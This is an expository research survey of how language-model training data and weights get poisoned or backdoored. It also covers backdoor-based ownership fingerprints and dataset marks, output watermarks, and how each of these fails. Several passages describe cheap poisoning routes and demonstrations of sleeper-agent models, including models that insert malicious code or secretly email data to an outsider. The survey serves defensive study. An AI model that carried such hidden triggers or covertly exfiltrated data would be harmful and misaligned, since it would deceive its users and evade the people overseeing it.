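The image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions or names, because storing and sharing the images would be expensive and could raise privacy and copyright problems. Each developer downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the maintainers compiled the list. By then, some addresses may have new owners, who can put different images there. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. New datasets had the same weakness. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it came out, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images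 for under $1,000.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six domains from each one, served no images, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the data), and it misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. That model matches images with captions, so the result is only indirect evidence about text models.

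The Wikipedia findings are more relevant to text models. Developers usually train on periodic copies of Wikipedia, called snapshots. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before then keeps the vandalised text permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated from public editing records, without making any edits themselves, that an attacker could get malicious changes into 6.5% of English articles. In other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers expect editing limits and bans to keep a real attacker below these figures. A much smaller share could still be enough, since Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with only 250 documents.

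Dataset maintainers can fix the problem with image lists by publishing a hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes. Six of the ten datasets now do this, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular download tool. But the check also rejects images that someone has only resized or saved in another format. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

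Wikipedia could hold back each snapshot and add moderators' corrections before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that moderators catch from 50% to 90%. This wouldn't suit Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which Raffel and colleagues took T5's pretraining text, because it has no moderators who check changes to the pages. Comparing the pages with a trusted original wouldn't suit it either, because no such original exists.

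### How instruction datasets review contributions

Super-NaturalInstructions distributes its examples as files, so developers receive the same text that was available to the reviewers. An attacker would therefore have to get poisoned examples through the review, which focuses much more on each task's instruction than on its instances. A hash wouldn't reveal the poisoning, because it would match the version the reviewers accepted.

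There seem to be no estimates of how often poisoned contributions to public fine-tuning datasets would get past reviewers, as there are for Wikipedia. One reason may be that a fair test is hard to run. Submitting poisoned data without permission would damage the dataset, but asking for permission would alert the reviewers. Developers also get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and researchers know little about how easily an attacker could infiltrate those contractors.

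Maintainers could make poisoning harder by having reviewers read more instances and by limiting how many tasks one person can contribute. A limit would help most against attacks that need poison in many tasks, like the all-task attack by Wan and colleagues, and less against attacks on a single kind of task.

### Demonstrations on public models

In July 2026, several news sites reported that security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear had poisoned an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) in about an hour for under $100. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) identifies Paxton-Fear as a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and an advocate for the security company Semgrep.

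Antipov (2026) gives a more detailed account in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта*, which links to Paxton-Fear's own post on X. Paxton-Fear first trained the model to use a different coding style, which it kept using even when told to stop. Paxton-Fear then used ten more training examples to teach it to write code with a serious security flaw. The flaw appeared regularly, even in code for unfamiliar subjects. Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to corrupt than smaller ones.

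Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, presents the test as evidence that open-weight models can be compromised without detection. Antipov's account supports a narrower conclusion. It gives no model name, success rate or comparison with the original model, and a comparison is needed because unmodified models also sometimes write insecure code. It mentions no trigger, so this may have been poisoning without a backdoor. The $100 covered only changing the model, and a real attacker would also have to persuade people to use the altered copy.

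Other demonstrations tied the bad behaviour to a particular kind of work. Antipov describes a model, made by David Kaplan of the company Origin, that secretly emailed data to an outsider while working on drug development. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher fine-tuned five open-weight models to insert malicious code when editing the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The models did so in 100% of the kernel edits tested and behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried.

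Microsoft published two reports on corrupted models in November 2026. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, discuss poisoning after pretraining, through either datasets or saved copies of a model. They warn that both can let an attacker run code on a victim's computer. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes an attack that needs no poisoned data. Researchers turned a capable agent into a "sleeper agent" by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units in its network. They found that the most advanced AI agents could detect such edits. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that Microsoft had not yet seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

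Paxton-Fear, the AISLE researcher and the Microsoft neuron-editing team all changed the models directly. Their results show what someone could do by publishing a corrupted copy of a model, which is a different threat from a volunteer slipping a few poisoned examples into a public dataset. The demonstrations also mostly involve coding and agents, for which developers generally use decoder-only models.

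Security specialists disagree about how well users can protect themselves. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably detect tampering in a model, even with access to its weights, and calls for independent auditors. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that outsiders can at least examine open weights, whereas a company can change a closed model without telling its customers. It adds that a corrupted copy has a different hash from the official release, so users can avoid it by accepting only the official version.

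That is a good defence against altered copies, but it wouldn't stop a backdoor that came from the developer's own training data, because the official release would contain the backdoor and still have the correct hash. The reply also cites a detector that scored above 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing, at recognising backdoors that Anthropic had planted in its own models. Because Anthropic planted them itself, the score is weaker evidence about backdoors designed by an unknown attacker.

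### Campaigns to spoil training data

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (August 2026) describes a growing online movement that hopes to make future models less useful by feeding them false or corrupted material.

The movement's stated aim is to make models worse in general, which doesn't require a trigger but may be hard to achieve. Carlini and colleagues note that neural networks tolerate large amounts of random error in their training data, but that tiny amounts of carefully designed poison can change specific behaviours. Thousands of people posting random nonsense could therefore have less effect than one skilled attacker.

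An announcement also doesn't establish that any developer collected the material, kept it after filtering, or trained a worse model on it. Chatbots already make confident mistakes, so even if a new model made more of them, it would be hard to show that the campaign was responsible. Developers are in the best position to find out because they can check their data for the material.

### Confirmed attacks

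Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files from a backdoor the model has learned. A confirmed attack from May 2026 used malicious code. According to SkillSafe's *Open-OSS/privacy-filter*, someone uploaded an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The imitation spent 18 hours at the top of the site's trending list and had about 244,000 downloads. The security company HiddenLayer found that one of its files installed a program that steals information from Windows computers, and Hugging Face removed the upload.

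The number of victims was probably well below 244,000, since the malware worked only on Windows and people can download a file without running it. Still, the case suggests that a convincing imitation can spread quickly. Paxton-Fear's test didn't address distribution, and an attacker might be able to distribute a backdoored model the same way. Hugging Face can remove such imitations and verify the accounts of well-known developers, but malware scans would not reveal a backdoor in the weights.

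Older attacks on Gmail's spam filter and Microsoft's Tay chatbot changed what those systems learned, but neither was an instruction-tuned text-to-text model. In July 2026, Semgrep wrote that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open-source models.

Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks on two of the image datasets they studied by searching for web domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In one dataset, they found a single suspicious domain, whose new owner was using it to show advertisements. In the other, they checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found nothing malicious.

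### Why the lack of known cases is weak evidence

A poisoned model can be in use for years without anyone noticing. Microsoft points out that such a model behaves normally under almost all conditions, and Banerjee, who writes about AI policy, says poisoned data may leave no obvious trace in the finished model. A developer who found poisoned data might not announce it, because companies rarely publish audits of their training data.

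A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that attackers have backdoored at least one widely used model. If such an attack had an 80% chance of becoming public, the lack of known cases should lower that estimate to about 17%:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 0.17

If the attack had a 10% chance of becoming public, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real chance of discovery.

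This uncertainty doesn't justify assuming that hidden attacks are common, because attackers may have easier options. The criminals on Hugging Face could steal information without training a model or waiting for a user to type a trigger, and prompt injection doesn't require access to the training process.

The search by Carlini and colleagues is somewhat more informative than a general lack of reports, because they knew what signs to look for and, for one dataset, could compare the images with the originals. But it covered only one attack method on two image datasets, and it ended in 2022. Maintainers of instruction datasets could run a similar search, since sites such as GitHub record who submitted each change and when. The published results would be useful evidence even if the search found nothing.

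## Experiments that use backdoors to prove who owns a model or dataset

A company that publishes a model's weights may forbid commercial use or require credit, but anyone can fine-tune the files, rename the result and sell access to it. Comparing weights doesn't reliably expose such copies. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) measured the distance between the weights of Llama 2 7B and those of other models. Three unrelated models were at distances between 115 and 145, while one model derived from Llama 2 7B was farther away, at 189, because its makers had trained it so heavily.

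A model's owner can plant a backdoor before release by training the model to give a secret response to a secret trigger. Later, the owner sends the trigger to a suspect model. An unrelated model would almost never give the secret response, so a match suggests that the suspect model is a copy. Persistence is useful here because the backdoor has to survive the copier's own fine-tuning.

Researchers use similar methods to answer three different questions:

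| Question | Kind of mark | What the owner tests |
|---|---|---|
| Which system wrote this text? | Output watermark | The text |
| Which model did someone use to make this one? | Model fingerprint | The suspect model |
| Did the developer train on this dataset? | Dataset mark | The suspect model |

Many papers call all three "watermarks", which makes their claims easy to confuse. For example, a fingerprint that shows a company copied a model doesn't show that the model wrote a particular essay.

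### From image classifiers to BERT

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) used backdoors to mark image classifiers while preserving their accuracy on ordinary images. Language models pose a further problem because users' fine-tuning may erase the mark.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Watermarking Pre-trained Language Models with Backdooring*, tried to make a watermark in BERT survive fine-tuning. They changed only the vectors that represent the trigger words, which fine-tuning tends to alter less than the weights in higher layers. The trigger was either a rare word or a few common words that rarely occur together. After they planted the watermark for several tasks at once and fine-tuned the model, it gave the owner's chosen label to 72% to 100% of test texts containing the trigger, depending on the task and trigger.

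The method was less dependable for marking BERT for a single task. In one case, fine-tuning cut the rate from nearly 100% to 7%. The owner also has to know in advance which tasks users will train the model for. That is a serious limitation for a text-to-text model, which people can fine-tune for almost anything.

### Instructional Fingerprinting

*Instructional Fingerprinting* removed this requirement. The paper shares authors with Xu and colleagues' study of instruction triggers and builds on that study's finding that such backdoors mostly survive further training.

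The researchers created ten secret prompts, each combining a random-looking string of characters with a short instruction, and trained the model to answer all of them with the same Japanese word. They added five ordinary instruction examples per secret prompt to keep the model from producing nonsense in general, so the training set had at most 60 examples. Marking a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights took less than a minute on one chip. The researchers estimated that the method of Gu and colleagues could take 280 minutes because it would need about 14,000 examples, though their own appendix gives 233 minutes. Both figures are rough because they had no code from the earlier study to run.

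The results cover ten decoder-only models and mT5, a multilingual text-to-text model, although a summary table in the paper counts eleven decoder-only models and one encoder-decoder. To imitate users, the researchers fine-tuned ten of the marked models on each of five instruction datasets, one of them drawn from Super-NaturalInstructions, and the remaining model on a set of conversations. They then counted how many of the ten secret prompts still produced the secret word:

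| Kind of mark | Ten decoder-only models | mT5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-word trigger | 0% | 6% |
| Common-word trigger borrowed from Gu and colleagues | 14–30% | 32% |
| Instructional fingerprint, all weights trained | 32–44% | 78% |
| Instructional fingerprint with a private adapter | 100% | 100% |

The plain fingerprint lasted much better in mT5 than in any decoder-only model. This might be because of mT5's encoder-decoder design, or because it was trained on text in many languages and the secret strings mixed Chinese and Japanese characters. Results from one model aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

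The 100% result comes from a version in which the publisher trains the model's embeddings (the vectors for its vocabulary) and a small add-on called an adapter, then releases the embeddings and keeps the adapter secret. To test a suspect model, the publisher combines its embeddings with the secret adapter and the rest of the original model. The test therefore shows only that the suspect model's embeddings came from the publisher. Fine-tuning methods such as LoRA usually leave the embeddings unchanged, in which case the test can hardly fail. The test also requires the suspect model's weights, which somebody selling access to a stolen model would keep private.

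For suspect models that can only be prompted, the researchers rewrote the secret prompt as a conversation and trained the model on the answer alone. They tried this on four decoder-only models, fine-tuning each one separately on three datasets. Eleven of the 12 fine-tuned models still gave every secret answer, and the other gave 75% of them. Similar prompts sometimes worked too, up to 36% of the time in one model, which makes it easier for a stranger to find the mark by accident.

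### Marking a dataset

Dataset owners have less control than model publishers because somebody else does the training. They can plant a secret sentence in the data and check whether a model outputs it, but many developers remove duplicate text or stop their models from reproducing training data.

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, avoided this problem by using a secret that never appears in the dataset. The secret is a random prompt paired with a random response. The researchers crafted other texts that push a model's weights in roughly the same direction as training on the secret would. A model trained on these texts learns to answer the prompt with the secret response.

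Bouaziz and colleagues tested this on decoder-only models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights, which they trained from scratch. The crafted texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, or under 500,000 of the 10 billion tokens used to train the largest model. The models' scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

To test a suspect, the owner sends the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's most likely next tokens. Suppose the owner looks at the top 20 out of a vocabulary of 49,136. Because the response is random, a model that never saw the dataset has a 20 in 49,136 chance of including any given token, or about 0.04%. The main experiment used four secrets with responses of five tokens each, so there were 20 tokens to check. The chance of finding, say, exactly 17 of them would be

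(number of ways to choose 17 of 20) × (20/49,136)¹⁷ ≈ 1,140 × (0.000407)¹⁷ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵⁵

The reported p-value for the largest model was 1.09 × 10⁻⁵⁵. This is the probability that a model not trained on the dataset would match the secret at least this well, not the probability that the developer is innocent. The test would give the same result if the developer had unknowingly trained on a web archive that included the dataset.

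The calculation also assumes that the owner chose the response at random beforehand. Anyone can send a random prompt to a model, write down the answer and claim it was their secret all along. A court would therefore need evidence that the owner chose the prompt and response before the model existed.

### Why the false-positive rate matters

A test with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about ten of every 1,000 innocent developers. An owner who tests many models will eventually find a match by chance unless the rate is very low, and a court needs to know the rate.

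Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that membership inference, the usual method of detecting training data, can't provide such proof. The method looks for signs that a model is unusually familiar with a text. To measure how often this gives false alarms, the text's owner would need to see how the same model behaves without that text in its training data. Nobody outside the company that trained the model knows exactly what the rest of the data was, and retraining a large model would cost too much anyway. Adding a randomly chosen mark to the text avoids this problem because the owner knows the probability of a chance match without retraining the model.

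The difference was large in the *Winter Soldier* experiments. Membership inference on 1,000 ordinary training samples gave a p-value of 0.02, which would be weak evidence after testing even a few dozen models.

A tiny p-value doesn't measure how often the test misses a real copy. Bouaziz and colleagues didn't test whether the secret survives instruction tuning or other later training. A developer could discard the crafted texts before training, because they read like gibberish and a standard quality filter rated all of them low. The owner has to know which tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) the developer will use, and can't protect a dataset that is already public.

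Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, use a mark that should be harder to filter out. They make small edits that preserve the meaning of a text but cause randomly chosen pairs of words to occur together more often. After fine-tuning on the edited texts, a model also generates these pairs together more often. In tests on four base models and three datasets, they detected the mark with p-values below 0.01, even when marked text made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning tokens. These p-values are far weaker evidence than 10⁻⁵⁵, but the test requires only text that the model has generated.

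### When a mark disappears or becomes known

In 2026, Fu, Peng and colleagues suppressed several kinds of backdoor fingerprint (*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*), so a failed fingerprint test doesn't show that a model was developed independently.

To prove ownership, the owner may have to reveal a fingerprint's secret prompt and answer, which other people who copied the model can then block. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, say that owners should assume a fingerprint is useless after a single test, so they propose planting thousands. They put 24,576 fingerprints into the decoder-only Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, with little loss on standard benchmarks. By their count, earlier methods had planted at most about 100.

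The fingerprint prompts look like ordinary questions, and each secret answer is plausible but unusual by the model's own predictions. Teaching the model a completely random answer requires a bigger change, which does more damage and is easier to lose. In a test with 1,024 fingerprints, 77% survived fine-tuning on Alpaca's instruction data, compared with 9% when the answers were random and the protective training was the same. The share fell as the number of fingerprints grew, but over 60% of 8,192 (more than 4,900) still survived.

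Sensible answers create a different problem, since an unmarked model might give one by chance. Nasery and colleagues limit this risk by choosing each answer at random from k candidates and requiring many matches:

false-positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

Here M is the number of fingerprints the owner tests and m is the number of matches needed to claim ownership. The experiments mostly used k = 3, so an unmarked model could match as many as a third of the fingerprints. If the owner tests ten and requires five matches, the formula limits the false-positive rate only to about 57%, which is too high to prove ownership. If the owner tests 1,000 and requires 500, the limit is about 7 × 10⁻²⁵. An owner can also plant a different set of fingerprints in each customer's copy of a model to identify which customer leaked it.

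### False claims of ownership

Most of these experiments assume an honest owner and a dishonest copier, but the accuser may be the dishonest one. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) showed how an accuser could search for unusual inputs that make independent models behave as if the accuser had marked them. The false claims always succeeded against the ownership tests that fit the paper's general description of such tests, and one target was Amazon's commercial Rekognition service. *FIT-Print* (2025) found the same weakness in three methods that identify a model by its natural responses to test inputs, and proposed a design meant to resist false claims.

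Planted backdoors allow other kinds of fraud. A publisher could choose a prompt so ordinary that many models would give the "secret" answer. It could also add a fingerprint to a rival's model and present the altered copy as evidence. *Instructional Fingerprinting* put three fingerprints into one model in succession, and all three still worked perfectly. The researchers compare this to a software licence that requires the original author's notice to be kept. It also means that finding someone's fingerprint in a model doesn't prove they made it.

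The researchers suggest that publishers register their secrets with a trusted third party when they release a model. Unregistered claims would then be invalid, and the registration dates would help show whose mark came first. The arbiter should also test the version that the accused publisher released, rather than the accuser's copy. They acknowledge that the third party could leak the secrets, and that setting up a fair one may be harder than running the test.

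Russinovich and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model!*, introduced Chain & Hash, which can reduce the need for trust by using a hash function to tie each secret question to its answer. Because the hash function determines the answer, the owner can't choose one to match what a model already says. They argue that forging a claim is practically impossible without fine-tuning the model, though a dishonest claimant who can fine-tune a copy could still add a mark to it.

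*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) re-tested this method with ten questions and 256 possible answers on three decoder-only models with 3 to 7 billion weights. The marked models gave 70% to 90% of the secret answers, and the unmarked ones gave none. An owner can claim a model if at least two answers match. If an unmarked model were equally likely to give any of the 256 answers, it would reach two matches by luck about once in 1,500 attempts. That rate is low enough to justify an investigation, but a court might reasonably ask for more than two matches.

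### Fingerprints without a fixed answer

A test that looks for an exact secret answer can fail if whoever copied the model changes its settings or compresses its weights. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen et al., 2025) replaces the secret answer with a statistical pattern. The owner trains the model to favour certain tokens, chosen with a secret key, whenever it writes on a particular kind of material, such as text in French. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it many questions in French, pools the answers and counts the favoured tokens. If 25% of tokens would be favoured ones by chance, finding 600 in 2,000 instead of about 500 would be strong evidence of copying.

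No single answer looks odd, and the owner can calculate the false-positive rate. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, also say the method survives fine-tuning and compression better than backdoor fingerprints do. But they found it did much more damage than the original tests suggested. In their reproduction on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, accuracy on a French benchmark fell only from 64% to 61%. When the model wrote French stories, however, its perplexity rose from 4.6 to 28.3, and a language-model judge's average score fell from 7.8 to 3.7. The benchmark didn't detect this because multiple-choice questions don't measure how well a model writes.

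Weakening the habit improved the writing but made the fingerprint harder to detect. Halving its strength still left perplexity more than twice that of the unmarked model, and at a quarter of the original strength the fingerprint fell below the detection threshold. Hwang and colleagues balanced the two better by favouring a token only when the model already gave it nearly the same probability as the most likely token. This leaves fewer traces in each answer, which matters less for a fingerprint than for an output watermark because the owner can query the model as often as necessary.

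### Useful backdoors are still hidden behaviours

Owners can use backdoors for more than proving ownership. *Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) planted four kinds of backdoor in decoder-only models with 7 to 13 billion weights. A secret trigger made the model refuse harmful requests, adopt a set style, give otherwise restricted answers or identify its maker. Training used 200 examples with the trigger and 200 without. On average, the behaviour appeared 97% of the time with the trigger and less than 2% of the time without it.

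Most of these backdoors survived further training on general instructions, but training on code weakened some of them. Losing a refusal trigger this way is more worrying than losing an ownership mark, because people may be relying on the trigger for safety. Li and colleagues report little harm to the models' general abilities, but on one of their five tests every model scored exactly 50%, the score expected from guessing between two answers, so that test could hardly have detected any harm.

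A customer who discovers that a model reacts strangely to a secret string can't easily tell whether the owner planted a harmless mark or an attacker planted a harmful backdoor. The owner has good reason not to explain, because publishing the trigger would ruin the mark. Li and colleagues call for tools that list a model's triggers and check them against those its maker has declared. The maker might have to declare ownership marks to an auditor in confidence.

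Defences against malicious backdoors could also erase the backdoors that owners use to mark their models. A method such as MB-Defense, which trains a model to ignore triggers it has never seen, has no obvious way to distinguish an owner's trigger from an attacker's. *BackFlush* (2026) tries to remove malicious backdoors while keeping the owner's mark verifiable. It assumes that the owner marks the model when creating it and that an attacker poisons it afterwards, so it doesn't cover an owner who plants a malicious backdoor alongside the ownership mark.

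## What poisoning means for watermarks and the provenance of outputs

Testing for a fingerprint requires access to the suspect model. An output watermark is a statistical signal in the text itself, so a teacher or dataset maintainer with the right software can test a passage without that access. At best, the result shows which system produced the text, but not whether anyone had tampered with the system.

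### How a watermark gets into a text

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced a scheme that many later watermarks build on. The service that runs the model repeats four steps for every token:

1. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a score.
2. The service combines a secret key with the previous token to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens.
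3. The service adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every favoured token.
4. The service turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token.

The split changes at every step, so the scheme doesn't favour any one word throughout the text. A detector with the same key can reconstruct each split and count the favoured tokens without running the model.

The watermark builds up mainly where the model has several plausible next tokens, and it barely affects text where only one is likely. If δ is 2, the odds of choosing a favoured token rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Favoured tokens that together held half of the probability would then hold 88%. But if a single unfavoured token had a probability of 99.9%, its probability would stay above 99%.

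### Testing a text

If the favoured list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, a person who doesn't know the key will use favoured tokens about that often. For a text of T tokens, of which G are favoured, the detector computes

z = (G − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

Suppose γ is one half and a 200-token text contains 140 favoured tokens. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so z = (140 − 100) / 7.07 = 5.7. About one in 130 million unwatermarked texts would score that high.

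Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z exceeds 4, which in this example takes about 128 favoured tokens. The false-positive rate is then about 3 in 100,000, so a site that checked a million human-written posts would wrongly flag about 30. *Mark Your LLM* (2025) mentions a looser threshold as an example, a p-value of 0.05, which would wrongly flag about 50,000 of those posts.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues used OPT-1.3B, a decoder-only model, to generate about 500 continuations of news-like text, each about 200 tokens long. With γ at one half and δ at 2, the texts averaged 159.5 favoured tokens, and 98.4% passed the threshold. The failures were mostly texts where the model had little choice of next token, such as templates full of dates and near-copies of text from its training data.

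Light editing doesn't remove the watermark from a long text. In a stricter version of the scheme, which never uses unfavoured tokens, changing 200 of 1,000 tokens can make at most 400 tokens unfavoured, because each change also affects the split for the next token. The remaining 600 favoured tokens still give z = 6.3. Repetition can cause false alarms. If "Obama" is a favoured token after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name often will score too high. The detector can avoid this by counting each pair of tokens only once.

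### When the model behind the watermark has a backdoor

Suppose a watermarking service runs a summarizer with a backdoor that slants any summary mentioning a certain politician. The service adds δ to the model's scores however the model arrived at them. A slanted summary would therefore get the same watermark as any other, and a detector would correctly attribute it to the service. A reader who took the watermark as a sign of quality would be misled.

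This argument is based on the scheme's design, since Kirchenbauer and colleagues didn't test backdoored models. *BackFlush* similarly assumes in its formal set-up that the owner can still verify the ownership mark after an attacker has poisoned the model.

Some triggered outputs would have little or no watermark. A backdoor that produces a fixed sentence makes the model nearly certain of each token, so the watermark has almost no effect on which tokens it chooses. Short outputs are also hard to detect. With γ at one half, the highest possible z is the square root of the number of tokens, so even a perfectly watermarked text needs 16 tokens to reach 4. The poisoned models of Wan and colleagues answered with a word such as "positive", or with outputs that averaged two characters, which are too short for any detector to recognize from the text alone.

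A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence too. An operator might search its own logs for long outputs with unexpectedly low watermark scores, which could reveal a memorized malicious sentence. But the search would also return ordinary quotations and templates.

Nearly all the experiments on watermarks in weights and on traces in trained models used decoder-only models such as Llama and Qwen, and none used T5. The basic scheme should work on a text-to-text model, because T5's decoder also assigns a probability to every token, but it might need longer texts. A translation or a short factual answer leaves less choice of wording than a news story does. Fu, Xiong and Dong wrote about watermarks for such input-dependent text in 2023, but to detect AI-written text rather than poisoning.

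### Watermarks trained into a model's weights

Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the watermarking code. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore trained the watermark into the weights of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In one method, they trained a copy of the model to match the original's probabilities after the watermarking step. In the other, they trained the copy on 640,000 watermarked texts they had generated.

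Both methods worked for watermarks whose split depended on only the previous token. The median p-values were 7 × 10⁻⁹ and 8 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ when the service added the watermark during generation. When the split depended on the previous two tokens, the median p-value was about 0.1 for either method, far too high for reliable detection. Further training on ordinary web text removed the learned watermarks.

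Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, measured this loss on the same Llama model. They changed the watermarked model in ways that users commonly do, then had it continue 100 news-like texts. They set the detector to flag 5% of unwatermarked texts by mistake. These are the results for a watermark learned by the first method:

| Change to the model | Watermarked texts detected |
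|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| Storing each weight in 4 bits | 98–99% |
| Removing half of the weights | 98–100% |
| Merging equally with the unmarked original | 50% |
| LoRA on general web text, 500 steps | 76% |
| LoRA on general web text, 2,500 steps | 52% |
| Full fine-tuning on general web text, 500 steps | 35% |
| Full fine-tuning on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22% |
| LoRA on maths problems, 2,500 steps | 99% |
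| Full fine-tuning on maths problems, 2,500 steps | 55% |

The pattern resembles Luong and Chen's results on backdoors. Full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA, and training on general text, which was closer to the test material, did more damage than training on maths.

Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, found the same effect of subject matter in Llama 3.1 8B. At a stricter 1% false-positive rate, fine-tuning on German or maths cut watermark detection from about 98% to 15–25% on texts of the same kind. On other texts, detection fell to 28–40%.

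They also found a way to protect the watermark when users merge models, a common practice that combines the weights of two or more models into one. At each training step, they temporarily mixed the model with its unmarked original in random proportions and trained the mixture to produce the watermark. For one popular merging method, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points. Fine-tuning still weakened the watermark, but merging two fine-tuned models recovered some of the loss.

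Watermarks in a model's weights seem to fade faster than many backdoors. Xu and colleagues found that further training lowered the success rate of their FLAN-T5 backdoors by less than 5 points on average. One plausible reason is that ordinary text contradicts a watermark at almost every token, but contradicts a backdoor only if it contains the trigger. Ownership marks that appear only with a trigger also seem to last better. *R-CoT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports detection above 95% for one such mark after fine-tuning.

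If this explanation is right, a user who fine-tunes a downloaded model could remove its watermark but leave a backdoor in place. The studies used different models and training data, so this is only a hypothesis. An experiment could test it by putting a watermark and a backdoor in the same model and then fine-tuning it on clean text.

### Forged watermarks and poisoned data

An outsider can also use the training method that needs only watermarked texts to forge a watermark. Gu and colleagues collected answers from a watermarked Llama 2 chat model, discarded its refusals, and used the rest to train Alpaca, a less cautious model. On a set of harmful questions, the original model never gave a harmful answer, but the trained Alpaca did 71% of the time. These harmful answers had a median p-value of 0.002 in the watermark test, so a detector with a lenient threshold would attribute many of them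 to the original model.

A strict detector would flag far fewer harmful answers, because a p-value of 0.002 corresponds to a z of about 2.9, well below the suggested threshold of 4. The median harmful answer was 593 tokens long. Gu and colleagues nevertheless advise against using watermarks to blame a particular model. They recommend them only for detecting that a language model wrote a text, for example to enforce a rule against AI-written essays.

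Their result also suggests a poisoning attack in which someone adds another company's watermarked text to a public dataset, so that an innocent developer's model learns the watermark and its outputs seem to come from that company. This attack is hypothetical, and the amount of text required may make it impractical. Gu and colleagues trained only on watermarked text. When watermarked text is a small part of the training data, the model's ordinary outputs contain hardly any detectable signal.

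Few published studies seem to test poisoning aimed at an output watermark. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies a different case, in which the person who poisons a dataset also watermarks it. It claims to be the first work to use watermarking in data poisoning. It proves that under certain conditions both the poison and the watermark remain effective, so a valid watermark on a dataset is not evidence that the data is clean.

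A service that adds its watermark during generation is less exposed to poisoned training data, because the key and the splitting code are separate from the model. To change them, an attacker would have to break into the service. In an open model, the watermark is in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and later training can alter it.

### Traces in models trained on watermarked text

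Developers often use one model's answers to instruction-tune another. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether a watermark in those answers leaves a detectable trace in the new model. They had Llama 2 write 100,000 watermarked instruction-answer pairs, mixed these in various proportions with unwatermarked pairs, and trained the original Llama on the mixtures. Both models had 7 billion weights.

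Applying an ordinary watermark detector to the new model's outputs works poorly because the trace is weak. If the weights are available, a better test is to feed watermarked text through the model and record its most likely next token at each point. A model trained on such text will predict the tokens the watermark favours slightly more often than expected. The researchers scored 225,000 predictions to detect this small excess. When they had access only to the model's answers, they prompted it with instructions from the watermarked system and scored 600,000 tokens of the replies.

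The table shows how much watermarked training data was enough for a convincing result:

| What the tester can see | Tester has the exact training texts | Tester has only similar texts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | 1% of the data (p below 10⁻³⁰) | 5% (p below 10⁻⁵) |
| Only the model's answers | 1% (p below 10⁻¹⁰) | About 10% (p below 10⁻⁵) |

A second round of training on human-written text weakened the trace but didn't erase it. In one test, the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to about 10⁻⁸. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) explains that traces are easier to detect when a model has fitted the watermarked text more closely.

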